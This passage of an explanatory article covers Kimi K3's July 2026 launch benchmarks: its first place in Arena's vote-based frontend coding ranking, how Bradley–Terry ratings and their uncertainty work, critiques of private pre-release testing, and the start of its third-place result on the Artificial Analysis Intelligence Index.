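# Kimi K3's benchmark results at launch in July 2026

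## What is Kimi K3, and which models was it compared with?

Kimi K3 is a large language model from Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup that sells its products under the name Kimi. Moonshot launched it on 16 July 2026. The model takes in text, images and video, writes text and code, and can work with up to a million tokens at a time (a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one). It is an open-weight model, so anyone may download its parameters, the numbers learned in training that determine its output, and run it on their own machines within the limits of a licence. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was the largest known open-weight model.

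*Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, an article from the online school DeepLearning.AI, reports that K3 went straight to first place in the Frontend Code Arena, a ranking based on developers' votes, with 1,679 points. It also reports that K3 came third on the Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, with a score of 57. In Moonshot's own table of test results, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on most tests, but Kimi acknowledged in its launch post that K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall.

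### Moonshot AI and the two release dates

Moonshot's co-founder and chief executive is Yang Zhilin, who earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in 2019, according to O'Brien (2026), in *A Chinese Pink Floyd fan is giving Claude and Chat their own*. The Chinese technology group Alibaba is one of its backers. The company had been publishing open-weight models for a year before K3. Kimi K2 came out in July 2025, and its successors K2.5 and K2.6 each took the lead among open-weight models on the Artificial Analysis index. American firms were already building on these models. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, acknowledged basing one of its top products on K2.5.

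On 16 July, Moonshot offered K3 only as a service. People could use it on the Kimi website, in the company's apps, in a terminal program for programmers called Kimi Code, or through the API, which lets other software send requests to the model. It ran only at maximum reasoning effort, with lighter settings to follow. The weights came eleven days later. Until then, developers could not inspect, modify or run the model themselves, as Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) pointed out. Every outside test from launch week therefore measured K3 as Moonshot served it.

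Moonshot published the 1.56-terabyte weights on 27 July with a technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026). By then users could also choose low or high effort. The licence is less restrictive than a closed model's terms but more restrictive than an open-source licence. Its main restriction, quoted by Willison (2026) in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, applies to businesses that sell access to models as a service and whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, passes $20 million over twelve months. They need a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. K2 had a modified version of the permissive MIT licence, and some press reports, such as Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, wrongly described K3 as having the same one.

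Kimi K3.1 Pro has replaced K3 as Moonshot's newest model. It has the same 2.8 trillion parameters but was trained further. It scored 3.5 points higher than K3 on *JFinBench* (2026), a Japanese financial exam benchmark.

### What 2.8 trillion parameters means

K3 uses only a fraction of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token. It has a mixture-of-experts design, in which most layers contain many parallel sub-networks called "experts". Each of these layers has 896 experts, and a small routing component picks 16 of them for each token. Sixteen is just under 2 percent of 896, and 2 percent of the parameters is about 50 billion, which was the estimate at launch, before Moonshot had disclosed the true number. The model card released with the weights put it at 104 billion. The larger figure makes sense because some parts of the network process every token, including two shared experts and the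 attention layers, which relate each token to the text before it.

K3's total parameter count determines how much memory the machines need, and its active parameter count largely determines how much computation each token takes. Moonshot recommends a linked system of 64 or more AI chips, so an office computer can't run K3 even though the model is free to download. K2.6 had 1 trillion parameters with 32 billion active, according to *Kimi K2.6 matches open Qwen3.6 Max and DeepSeek V4*. K3 has about three times as many of each.

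K3's architecture also changed. In roughly three of every four attention layers, K3 keeps a fixed-size running memory of what it has read, whereas a standard model compares each new token with all the earlier ones. This reduces the computing resources needed to process very long inputs. Each layer can also draw selectively on the output of earlier layers. Moonshot estimates that these and other improvements made K3's training about 2.5 times as efficient as K2's, measured by how much the model improves for a given amount of computation.

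### The models K3 was measured against

In its results table, Moonshot compared Kimi K3 with five rival models, two from each of the two leading American companies and one Chinese model. Outside testers also included K2.6 to show Moonshot's progress over three months.

| Model | Maker | General release (2026) | Standing when K3 launched | List price per million tokens, input / output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
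| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic (US) | 9 June | Anthropic's best public model | $10 / $50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI (US) | 9 July | OpenAI's flagship | $5 / $30 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic (US) | 28 May | Overtaken by Fable 5 | $5 / $25 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI (US) | 23 April | Overtaken by GPT-5.6 Sol | $5 / $30 |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai (China) | June | Leading open-weight model until K3 | – |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot AI (China) | 20 April | K3's predecessor | $0.95 / $4 |
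| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI (China) | 16 July | New | $3 / $15 |

Release dates matter a lot when a model is said to "beat Claude" or "beat GPT". Opus 4.8 was Anthropic's flagship when it was released at the end of May (Axios, *Anthropic releases new model, Opus 4.8*, 2026). Less than two weeks later, Anthropic released Fable 5, which gave the public access to a more powerful class of model, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*. Fable 5 is Claude Mythos 5 with added safeguards; Anthropic supplies Mythos 5 itself only to a limited group. Fable 5 entered the Artificial Analysis index four points above Opus 4.8, according to *Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5*.

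Anthropic suspended Fable 5 on 12 June to comply with US export controls and restored it on 1 July, according to a company notice that Willison (2026) reproduced. During the suspension, which ended fifteen days before K3 appeared, Opus 4.8 was again the best Anthropic model available to the public.

GPT-5.5 had lost its place as OpenAI's best model even more recently. In April, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) described it as the company's smartest model. OpenAI released Sol to a small group of partners on 26 June and to everyone on 9 July, one week before K3. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), published with the general release, reports that Sol scored about four points higher than GPT-5.5 on the Artificial Analysis index, a gap similar to the one between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. K3 therefore outperformed Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which had very recently been the best models their makers sold, but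 not their replacements, Fable 5 and Sol.

GLM-5.2 comes from Z.ai, a Chinese startup also known as Zhipu. It had led open-weight models for about a month, so it is the natural open model to compare with K3. Moonshot's table includes no Google models. Leaving them out probably didn't make any model look better, since Gemini 3.5 Flash, the better of the two Gemini models in OpenAI's July results, scored 50.2 on the same index, below all four American models in the comparison.

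K3's price also set it apart from earlier Chinese releases. According to a comparison of list prices in The Decoder's *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5*, it costs more than three times as much per token as K2.6 and exactly as much as Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic's mid-range model. Input costs $3 per million tokens, or $0.30 if the service has recently processed it and kept it in its cache. K3 is still much cheaper than the two models ahead of it, with an output price half of Sol's and less than a third of Fable 5's. The reasoning a model writes before its answer counts as output, so a model that reasons at length can cost more per task than its per-token price suggests.

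### Terms that the results depend on

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which testers use to compare models. In GPQA Diamond, a typical older benchmark, the model answers each difficult science question in a single step, and its score is the percentage it gets right. K3 scored 93.5% in Moonshot's run.

Most of the launch results come from agentic tasks, in which the model takes many steps with tools before delivering a result. In Terminal-Bench 2.1, for example, it has to complete jobs on a computer's command line, which involves planning, running commands, reading the output and correcting its mistakes.

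A model cannot run commands by itself, so agentic tests need a harness, the software that passes the model the task, gives it tools and carries out its actions. The same model can score differently in different harnesses. On Moonshot's in-house coding benchmark, K3 scored 72.9 in Moonshot's Kimi Code and 73.7 in Anthropic's Claude Code.

Reasoning effort is a setting for how much a model reasons before it answers, and its levels have different names at different companies. OpenAI says the "max" setting of GPT-5.6 gives the model more time than "xhigh" to explore alternatives and check its work. In Moonshot's table, GPT-5.5 ran at xhigh and all the other models ran at max. Results at max show what a model can do when cost and waiting time matter little, but most people don't use models that way.

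The last term, fallback, applies only to Fable 5. Anthropic's safeguards stop that model from answering certain requests, such as some in cybersecurity, and send them to the weaker Opus 4.8, whose answers then count toward Fable 5's score. On SWE-Marathon, a benchmark of long programming jobs, this happened on 35 percent of the tasks in Moonshot's run, and Moonshot warned that it may have lowered Fable 5's result. A score marked "with fallback" is therefore a fair measure of what a paying customer gets, but a less reliable measure of what Fable 5 could do on its own.

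### Three kinds of evidence

The three headline results are based on different kinds of evidence. Moonshot's table is the broadest, with 35 scores at launch, and the one Moonshot had the most control over. The company chose the benchmarks, including three it had built itself, ran many of the tests, and copied other scores from public leaderboards and its rivals' announcements. Readers can tell from the published notes which scores Moonshot measured and which it copied.

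Artificial Analysis does not sell a model of its own. It runs the same nine evaluations on every model and combines the results into a single index score, so developers do not choose which tests their models are scored on. A different choice of tests or weights could still change the order, particularly where models are a point or two apart. The index company's results are also not wholly separate from Moonshot's table, because two rows in that table, both on office-type knowledge work, come directly from Artificial Analysis.

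The Arena ranking is based on developers' preferences rather than an answer key. A developer asks for a web page or a small web application, two models whose names are hidden each build one, and the developer picks the better one. Thousands of such choices can capture qualities that a scoring rule misses, such as whether a page looks good or is pleasant to use. The results reflect the requests developers happened to make. On launch day, developers preferred K3 to every leading American model for this one kind of programming.

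## How did Kimi K3 come first in the Frontend Code Arena, and what does 1,679 mean?

The Frontend Code Arena ranks models by developers' blind votes on their frontend work, meaning the part of a website or app that people see and use. K3's launch-day rating of 1,679 put it ahead of Claude Fable 5 with 1,631 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 1,618, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. The gap between two ratings predicts how people would vote, so K3's 48-point lead over Fable 5 means voters would be expected to choose K3's work about 57 percent of the time. A single rating means little by itself and is not a percentage of tasks solved.

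The ranking in which K3 scored 1,679 has several names. The Decoder calls it "Code Arena: Frontend", and DeepLearning.AI calls it "Code Arena WebDev". Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the company's record of new models and rule changes, uses "Frontend Code Arena", "Code Arena: WebDev" and sometimes "Code Arena". This ranking is separate from Arena's Fullstack ranking, which opened on 28 July for complete applications, and from the coding category within its text ranking, where people judge written answers to programming questions.

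### From a request to a vote

A comparison starts with a user's request. LMArena's *The Next Stage of AI Coding Evaluation Is Here*, which introduced the system before LMArena was renamed Arena, gives the example of a markdown editor with a dark mode. This is a small program for writing text with simple formatting marks, with an option to show light letters on a dark background. Arena gives the request to two models and hides their names from the user.

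Each model then works as an agent, deciding what the program needs and using tools to create, read and edit files and run commands. For the markdown editor, a model might write the page's structure, appearance and behaviour in separate files, find that the dark-mode button does nothing, and fix it. Some requests lead to a single web page in HTML, the basic language of the web. Others lead to a project in React, a popular toolkit for building larger web apps, where the model has to keep many files consistent. Since February 2026 Arena has published separate rankings for these two kinds of work alongside the overall one.

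The user can watch the programs being built and then try them out. In the example, the user can type into both editors, switch dark mode on and off, and read the code. The user then votes for the better result. LMArena lists three qualities that voters assess: functionality (whether the program does what it should), usability (whether it is clear and responsive) and fidelity (whether it matches the request). Design and taste also count, and each voter decides how to weigh a good-looking page against one that works a little better. Critics of vote-based rankings see this freedom as a weakness.

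Arena records each comparison, including every file a model created or changed, the model's version and how long it took, so that it can remove unreliable votes later. Since September 2025 it has discarded votes from users with statistically abnormal voting patterns. It also filters for cases where a model revealed its identity. A voter who noticed "made by Claude" at the bottom of a page, for example, would no longer be judging blind.

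K3 ran at max effort, while GPT-5.6 Sol ran at xhigh, one level lower. Arena added Sol to the ranking on 10 July and ran it in Codex, OpenAI's harness for programming. Sol scored 1,618 points with this setup, and might have scored differently at max or in another harness.

### How the votes become a rating

Arena calculates its ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical method for ranking competitors from the results of their contests. Simply counting wins would favor a model that mostly faced old and weak competitors over one that had to face Fable 5 every time. The method corrects for this by giving each model a rating for its strength and assuming that the chance of winning depends only on the difference between the two models' ratings. Arena then finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. LMArena has published the code for this calculation.

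On the Elo scale, familiar from chess, the chance that voters prefer model A to model B is:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

R_A and R_B are the two models' ratings. If the ratings are equal, the exponent is zero and each model has a 50 percent chance of winning. If A is 400 points ahead, its odds of winning are ten to one, or a chance of about 91 percent.

For K3 against Fable 5, the difference R_B − R_A is 1,631 − 1,679 = −48. Dividing by 400 gives −0.12. Ten to the power of −0.12 is about 0.76, and 1 / (1 + 0.76) is about 0.57. For K3 against Sol, the difference is −61, and the same steps give 0.59. Based on these ratings, K3 would be expected to win about 57 of every 100 votes against Fable 5 and about 59 of every 100 against Sol.

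The Decoder described this as a wide lead. It was wide compared with the 13 points between Fable 5 and Sol, but fairly small for someone choosing between K3 and Fable 5. If a person tried both models on five requests, and K3 had the predicted chance of winning each one, there would still be a 37 percent chance that the person preferred Fable 5 on most of them.

The 57 percent is also a prediction based on all the votes, including those from K3's contests with other models, rather than K3's actual record against Fable 5. K3 might do better or worse than predicted in direct contests, because one model can be especially good at the things another does badly, and a single rating cannot capture that.

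### How certain was K3's lead?

Arena calculates a 95 percent confidence interval for each rating, a range that allows for the luck of which votes came in. The more votes a model has, the narrower its interval. The table shows the top nine places for the week of 3 to 9 August, about three weeks after the launch. It comes from *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of Arena's rankings by the Chinese technology site IT之家. Three of the models had joined the ranking since K3's launch: Claude Opus 5 from Anthropic, Qwen3.8-Max from Alibaba and DeepSeek V4 Flash from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The last column shows the result of applying the formula above to K3 and each opponent.

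| Place | Model | Rating | Votes | Predicted share for K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Opus 5 (max) | 1,686 ±11 | 4,029 | 48% |
| 2 | Kimi K3 (max) | 1,675 ±12 | 4,372 | – |
| 3 | Claude Opus 5 (high) | 1,670 ±10 | 5,145 | 51% |
| 4 | Qwen3.8-Max | 1,667 ±16 | 1,980 | 51% |
| 5 | Claude Fable 5 | 1,630 ±9 | 6,816 | 56% |
| 6 | GPT-5.6 Sol (xhigh, in Codex) | 1,620 ±9 | 6,903 | 58% |
| 7 | GLM-5.2 (max) | 1,588 ±9 | 6,924 | 62% |
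| 8 | DeepSeek V4 Flash (high) | 1,581 ±15 | 1,931 | 63% |
| 9 | Claude Opus 4.8 (thinking) | 1,565 ±8 | 9,549 | 65% |

By then K3 was 45 points ahead of Fable 5. The uncertainty in that gap is roughly 15 points either way, which is larger than the uncertainty in either rating alone. K3's true lead was therefore probably between 30 and 60 points, and its predicted share of the votes between 54 and 59 percent. That lead is too large to be explained by chance. The 11-point gap between Opus 5 and K3 is within the margin of error, as are K3's small leads over Opus 5 at high effort and over Qwen3.8-Max, so the top four models were effectively tied.

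K3 had a clearer lead over two other models from Moonshot's own comparison. It was 87 points ahead of GLM-5.2 and 110 points ahead of Opus 4.8, so voters would choose K3 over Opus 4.8 about two times out of three.

On launch day K3 had fewer votes, so its interval was wider. An interval shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of votes, so halving it takes about four times as many. With 1,000 votes, K3's interval would have been about ±25 points. Its 48-point lead over Fable 5 would still have been too large to put down to luck, even allowing for the uncertainty in Fable 5's rating. With only a few hundred votes, luck might have explained the lead.

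Many of those first votes probably dated from before the launch, because, as Axios warned, K3 had been publicly available for only hours when its result came out. Arena tests some models anonymously before their makers release them. Since September 2025, it has labelled such a model's score "preliminary" until enough people have voted after the release, because the public may bring different requests and judge differently. If Arena tested K3 in this way, 1,679 was a preliminary score. It proved to be a good estimate, because as more votes came in, K3's score fell only to 1,676 in the week of 27 July to 2 August and to 1,675 a week later.

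Fable 5's rating was also fairly new, based on about two weeks of voting when K3 overtook it. The model had been in the ranking since 10 June, but on 12 July Arena recalculated its rating using only votes cast since its suspension ended on 1 July.

Arena also divides the requests into seven domains. K3 was first in six and second in the seventh, Gaming, so its lead did not depend on one popular kind of request, such as landing pages or copies of existing designs.

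### The first Chinese model in first place

K3 placed much higher than Moonshot's earlier models. Its predecessor was in 18th place, according to Notebookcheck's *Kimi K3 tops AI benchmark in a first for Chinese models*. Kimi K2.7 Code, a version for programming that Moonshot released in June, entered the ranking in 19th place and was third among open models, according to LMArena's *Kimi-K2.7-Code lands as the #3 open model in the Code Arena*.

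Notebookcheck and The Decoder reported that no Chinese model had led this ranking before. Their claim covers only the eight months since 12 November 2025, when Arena moved its web development ranking to the new Code Arena system and restarted it without any votes from the older WebDev Arena. Arena reasoned that the two systems had different conditions and scoring methods, so mixing their votes would make the results unreliable.

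American companies dominated the early months of that period. LMArena's *WebDev Leaderboard* (2025), a snapshot from 16 December, lists only 31 models, with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the first five places. By early August 2026, as the table above shows, the Chinese companies Moonshot, Alibaba, Z.ai and DeepSeek each had a model in the first eight. K3 was the first of these models to reach the top, but the others were not far behind. Qwen3.8-Max came within eight points of it in its first full week.

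### Eleven days at the top

K3 was the clear leader for about eleven days, until late July. On 27 July, the day Moonshot published K3's weights, Arena added Claude Opus 5 to the ranking at two effort levels. IT之家's summary for the week ending 2 August listed Opus 5 at max effort first with 1,705 points and K3 second with 1,676. On 28 July, *Kimi K3登顶前端开发榜 AI大模型竞争转向场景落地* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial site 中财网, still had K3 in first place with 1,679 points and a lead of 48, but those figures were probably from before Arena added Opus 5.

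Opus 5's lead over K3 shrank from 29 points to 11 in Opus 5's second week, as its rating fell from 1,705 to 1,686 and K3's fell by one point. The expected share of votes for Opus 5 over K3 fell from about 54 percent to less than 52 percent. Opus 5's 19-point drop shows how much an early rating can move, and it makes the stability of K3's rating more notable.

Opus 5 soon lost first place too. On 2 September Alibaba released an update of Qwen3.8-Max with extra training in programming and office work. 东方财富网's *阿里更新旗舰模型Qwen3.8-Max 前端编程能力跃居全球第一* (2026) reported that the model's rating rose by 22 points to 1,691, ahead of Opus 5 and K3. Qwen3.8-Max was the second Chinese model to lead the ranking, less than seven weeks after K3 became the first.

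Between late July and late October, Arena added about forty models or new versions of models to its web development ranking. They included Fable 5.1 on 2 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 5 September, Claude Opus 5.5 on 23 September and a first Gemini 4 model from Google on 30 September. Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot's replacement for K3, joined on 23 October.

According to IT之家, the highest-ranked Chinese model in the week of 9 to 15 November was K3.1 Pro, in 12th place, so K3 had fallen to 13th or lower. Anthropic had the leading model again.

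The rankings for individual domains had also changed. K3 had led the Reference-Based Design ranking in July, but in the version Arena (2026) published on 23 November, Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 1,851 points, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon, both with 1,835. The highest-ranked Chinese model was Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, in tenth place with 1,775. Neither K3 nor K3.1 Pro was in the top fifteen, where the lowest rating was 1,723.

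### Why a rating from July cannot be compared with one from November

The highest rating was 1,518 in December 2025, 1,679 when K3 came out, and 1,851 in the Reference-Based Design list of late November 2026. The formula works only for ratings that Arena calculated together, from the same set of votes. It therefore can't be used to conclude from K3's 161-point lead over the December leader that voters would prefer K3 about 72 percent of the time.

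The Bradley–Terry model uses only the differences between ratings. If Arena added 100 points to every model's rating, K3 would have 1,779 and Fable 5 1,731, and the model would still give K3 a 57 percent chance of beating Fable 5. The votes therefore cannot determine whether the best model should have 1,700 points or 1,800. Someone has to choose a fixed point for the scale, and all the ratings can shift together when Arena recalculates them with new models and votes, even if no model has changed.

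The contests also change over time. K3's rating of 1,679 came from votes comparing it with the models available in July, on the requests users made then. By November it had new opponents, and users may well have asked for more ambitious apps as models improved. If the new requests suit some models better than others, the rating gaps between older models can change.

Arena has also changed how it calculates ratings, which can alter scores without any change in the models. In January 2026 the company began to apply its vote filters more consistently and warned that scores could shift more for models and rankings with few votes. In May it began to count votes from ordinary chats with one model, which it turns into comparisons between two. In July it recalculated Fable 5's rating.

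Ratings from different lists can't be compared either, even on the same day, because Arena calculates each list separately. IT之家 warns about this in its weekly summaries. Subtracting K3's overall rating from Opus 5.5's 1,851 points in Reference-Based Design therefore doesn't give an exact measure of Opus 5.5's lead. Inkling 2 Small, a cheap model from the American company Thinking Machines, has 1,678 points on the same list, almost exactly K3's launch score, but this doesn't show that it builds websites as well as K3 did in July.

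A sounder method is to track the gap between two models in the same ranking over time. Between launch and early August, K3's lead over Fable 5 went from 48 points to 45, and its lead over Sol went from 61 to 55. K3 had lost first place by then because a new model had entered above it, but voters still preferred its work to that of the two American models it had beaten in July.

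## How much do votes on web pages say about coding ability?

The votes are good evidence of how well a model can build a new website or small web app that people like and can use. They are much weaker evidence of how well it can do the rest of a programmer's work, because voters cannot see most of that work. K3 took first place for frontend work, but in the same week it came ninth in Arena's general text ranking and tenth in that ranking's coding category.

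### What a voter can and cannot check

People can usually tell within a few minutes of trying a program whether it looks good, works and does what the user asked. In the older WebDev Arena, voters saw applications even when they had errors, according to Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)*, so a model that produced a faulty page risked losing the vote.

How much a voter can check depends on the request. Arena sorted more than 250,000 requests from five months into seven overlapping categories and published an example of each. One user wanted a chess game that highlights legal moves and detects checkmate. Anyone who plays chess can quickly tell whether the knights move correctly, but might never notice a mistake in a rare move such as en passant. Another user wanted graphs of a function and its derivatives, and a voter who has forgotten calculus could easily miss a wrong curve. A third wanted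 a cryptocurrency tracker filled with sample data, so voters could not tell whether it would work with real accounts.

Security is even harder to judge this way. A login form looks and behaves the same whether the program behind it stores passwords safely or as plain text. Maintainability, meaning how easily another programmer could change the code later, shows only when someone tries. Voters may read the code, but few people can judge a long program by reading it. *BIGCODEARENA* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) points out that judging code this way is exhausting, often takes specialist knowledge, and leads people to misjudge whether the code is correct.

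The ranking also leaves out most work on existing software. All seven of Arena's example requests begin with "build" or "create". Professional programmers spend much of their time changing large programs that other people wrote. The right change may be only three lines long, and the hard part is finding where to make it without breaking anything else. A model could be excellent at building new web pages and mediocre at changing existing programs. Automatically scored coding tests, including several in Moonshot's table, cover more of this work.

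### Who votes

Axios described the voters as developers, but LMArena says Code Arena is for a broader group, including "knowledge workers" and "creative professionals" as well as developers and people who build AI models. The description doesn't include each group's share or level of programming experience.

Voters choose to take part and decide what to ask for, so they are not a representative sample of programmers or website users. Arena's older chat ranking had the same limitation. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), an audit of that ranking, noted that its user base leaned towards developers and that users' interests were uneven. A published sample of 33,000 conversations contained dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mentioned Chaucer.

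A mixed group may judge appearance and ease of use better than a panel of engineers, since most people who visit websites are not engineers. But someone who asks for a game out of curiosity and then closes the tab has little reason to look for hidden faults. In Arena's data, more practical requests, such as company sites, dashboards and shopping apps, made up a growing share, while games and simulations made up a shrinking one. The largest category, at about 29 percent, was Reference-Based Design, in which users ask for something modelled on a known product or site, such as a Windows 95 desktop with draggable windows.

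### Could private testing explain K3's lead?

Singh and colleagues argued in April 2025 that a few large companies were using anonymous pre-release tests to inflate their ratings on Chatbot Arena, as the chat ranking was then called. A company could test several versions of a model, publish the score of its favourite and withhold the others. The researchers combined records of about two million comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They also collected 5,800 comparisons from the site in early 2025 to look for codenamed models, and counted 27 from Meta shortly before it released its Llama 4 models and ten from Google.

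This can raise a rating even if all the versions are equally good. If a company tests ten identical copies of a model, luck will put some above their true strength, so the highest score will on average be too high. Singh and colleagues tried this with two identical copies of a small model from Cohere, the company where many of them worked. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. They also submitted slightly different versions of a larger model, two of which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

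LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed the size of the effect. It argued that the difference between the identical copies was ordinary chance, because their margins of error overlapped. It calculated that a company testing 50 versions would gain only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that this advantage would disappear as new votes came in. The audit's simulated gains were much larger but inconsistent. Its summary gives about 100 points for ten versions, while the main text gives about 50 points for twenty. LMArena said these figures came from an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions varied. It also said its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and applied to every company.

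A 17-point gap between identical copies is normal, as LMArena said, but Singh and colleagues were right that a company gains an advantage by picking the copy that happened to score higher. New votes correct that advantage. But if the versions really differ and voters prefer one version's style, they will go on preferring it after release. The company has then found the version that Arena's users like best, which may or may not be the best at coding.

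Arena now labels such scores preliminary at first, but it still allows this kind of selection. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, companies may test several versions, see the results privately and withdraw a version before its test ends. Arena adds only publicly released versions to the ranking. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to set a fixed limit, such as three versions at a time, and to publish every score, but the 2026 rules include neither change.

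The only evidence that Moonshot tested K3 anonymously is a rumour. *Kimi K3 已提前亮相？* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 雷峰网, reported that a mystery model called Kivine might be an early K3, if the rumour was true. There is better evidence for K3's successor. A model codenamed Kibitz appeared on Arena on 22 October, and an X account that tracks AI models found that it split text into tokens the way Kimi models do, according to 字母榜's *Kimi K3.1藏不住了* (2026). Arena added K3.1 Pro to its web development ranking the next day. If Kibitz was K3.1 Pro, Moonshot does test models anonymously, but this doesn't show how many versions of K3 it tried.

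Even so, luck cannot explain much of K3's 48-point lead over Fable 5. If Moonshot had tested ten identical copies of K3 with 1,000 votes each, the minimum for an Arena rating, the margin of error would have been about 25 points, and the highest-scoring copy would on average have been rated about 20 points too high. An inflated score would also have fallen as more people voted. If K3's first 1,000 votes had put it 40 points too high, its rating should have dropped by roughly 30 points by the time it had 4,372 votes, but it dropped by four.

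The audit's second concern was that companies whose models appear in the ranking can collect users' requests and train on them. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model with different amounts of Arena data and compared their answers with those of a Llama model. The copy trained without Arena data won 23.5 percent of the comparisons, while the one trained on 70 percent Arena data won 49.9 percent but did slightly worse on a general knowledge test. LMArena objected that an AI judge, not human voters, had scored the answers, on a fixed set of 500 questions.

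The experiment shows that a model can improve at the sort of thing Arena users ask for without improving generally. It doesn't show how many points such training would add in a human vote, least of all a vote on websites. Moonshot could have benefited in this way, because its earlier models had been in Code Arena for months. Its American competitors could have benefited at least as much. During the audit period, Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the chat ranking's data, while 83 open-weight models together received less than a third.

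### Do voters just prefer impressive pages?

A page with animation and 3D graphics may win a vote against a plainer one that works more reliably. In informal tests in October, users asked Kibitz for a drawing of a pelican riding a bicycle, an old favourite among developers. Kibitz produced an interactive page on which the user could change how fast the bird pedalled and switch from daylight to dusk. Extras like these are fun to try and could easily decide a vote between two models.

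BigCodeArena, Zhuo and colleagues' platform, offers some evidence of what voters respond to. Its users see two anonymous programs, run them, and can edit the code before voting. Over five months in 2025, the platform collected 14,123 conversations across ten models from more than 500 internet addresses. Fifteen volunteers with programming expertise also contributed. The ranking uses only the 4,731 comparisons in which the user had exchanged at least two messages with the models and the code had been run.

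In one example, a user asked for a photo gallery that would adapt to different screen sizes. Both models' code looked reasonable when read, but when it ran, one produced an attractive, working grid and the other did not. Running the code helped people judge both how it worked and how it looked. Zhuo and colleagues also checked whether models were winning because they had chosen a different language or toolkit. They recalculated the ranking using only pairs of programs made for the same environment, and then only pairs in the same language. The same two OpenAI models, o3-mini and o1-mini, were the top two each time.

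That result makes it less likely that a flashy toolkit is enough to win votes. But it doesn't show whether voters favor looks or function when programs use the same toolkit, and the models tested are much older than K3. Most AI judges predicted human votes better when they were given the results of running the code, including screenshots. That could be because voters care whether a program works or because they mostly care how it looks.

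Voters may also favour faster models. To prevent this, BigCodeArena shows the two programs only when both are finished, whereas Code Arena lets users watch programs being built. LMArena says it checks how changes to its interface affect voting, and Arena has found and corrected some biases in its other rankings. In May 2026, for example, it found that people comparing two models during ordinary chats tended to favour the one on the left.

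Arena can correct for voters' preference for the page on the left because a page's position has nothing to do with its quality. It can't correct for a taste for polish in the same way, because it asks voters to judge design. Design is also worth measuring. Y Combinator's *Design Arena*, which introduces a separate public ranking from Arcada Labs, reports that models able to pass bar exams still produced pages with white text on a white background. A model that avoids such mistakes is better at frontend work, but its code isn't necessarily safer or more correct.

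### K3's place in the text ranking

Arena's text ranking is a useful check because it also relies on blind votes but covers a much wider range of requests. People ask two models anything they like and compare the written answers. IT之家 reported that K3 entered the top ten for the first time in the week of 13 to 19 July. *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Enters Arena.ai Top 10* reports that it was ninth with 1,486 points, level with GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. K3 was tenth in the coding category.

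In a later list, K3 had fallen to 11th overall, with 1,485 points, and risen to eighth in coding. Fable 5 was first overall with 1,508. With a 23-point gap, voters would be expected to prefer Fable 5's answer to K3's about 53 percent of the time. In frontend work, they would be expected to prefer K3's answer 57 percent of the time. K3 clearly led Sol in frontend work but tied with it in text.

K3 was therefore close to the best models in general conversation, but ahead of them only in building web pages. Its lower rank in the coding category doesn't prove that its code was worse than that of the models above it, because voters there judge written answers and may miss mistakes if they don't run the code. But if K3 had been the best programmer in general, it would probably have ranked higher than tenth or eighth.

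K3's lead was a good reason to try it first for a new landing page, a prototype or a small browser game, because the buyer can look at the result, much as Arena's voters did, and ask for changes. The votes gave little reason to choose K3 over Fable 5 or Sol for a payment system or a ten-year-old program that many people depend on. For that kind of work, a company would need to test the models on its own code and have someone check the changes for security flaws.

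## How did Kimi K3 come third on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index?

Kimi K3 came third because it did well on the two tests that counted most, office work and command-line jobs, and scored close to the leading models on most of the others. On 17 July 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it 57 points, behind Claude Fable 5 (60) and GPT-5.6 Sol (59) and ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 (56) and GPT-5.5 (55). The index is a weighted average of nine tests and covers much of what Arena's voters couldn't check, such as whether a program passes a full set of automated tests.

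Artificial Analysis described K3 as comparable in intelligence to Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 but behind Fable 5 and Sol. This comparison is more useful to a buyer than K3's rank, since only two points separated third place from fifth. Six companies had a model above 50 points, up from two in early June, according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026). K3's lead was much clearer among open-weight models, where it scored six points more than GLM-5.2 and 13 more than its predecessor, K2.6.

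### What version 4.1 tested

Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 4.1 of the index on 16 June, a month before K3 came out. The new version replaced three tests with harder ones and dropped IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, because the best models all scored too high for it to distinguish between them. It also gave more weight to agentic tasks, with three agentic tests, GDPval-AA, Terminal-Bench and τ³-Bench Banking, now making up half of a model's score.

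The table lists the nine tests with their published weights. AA-Omniscience has two rows because it counts twice, once for right answers and once for avoiding wrong ones. The last two columns reconstruct K3's index score of 57 by multiplying each test score by its weight.

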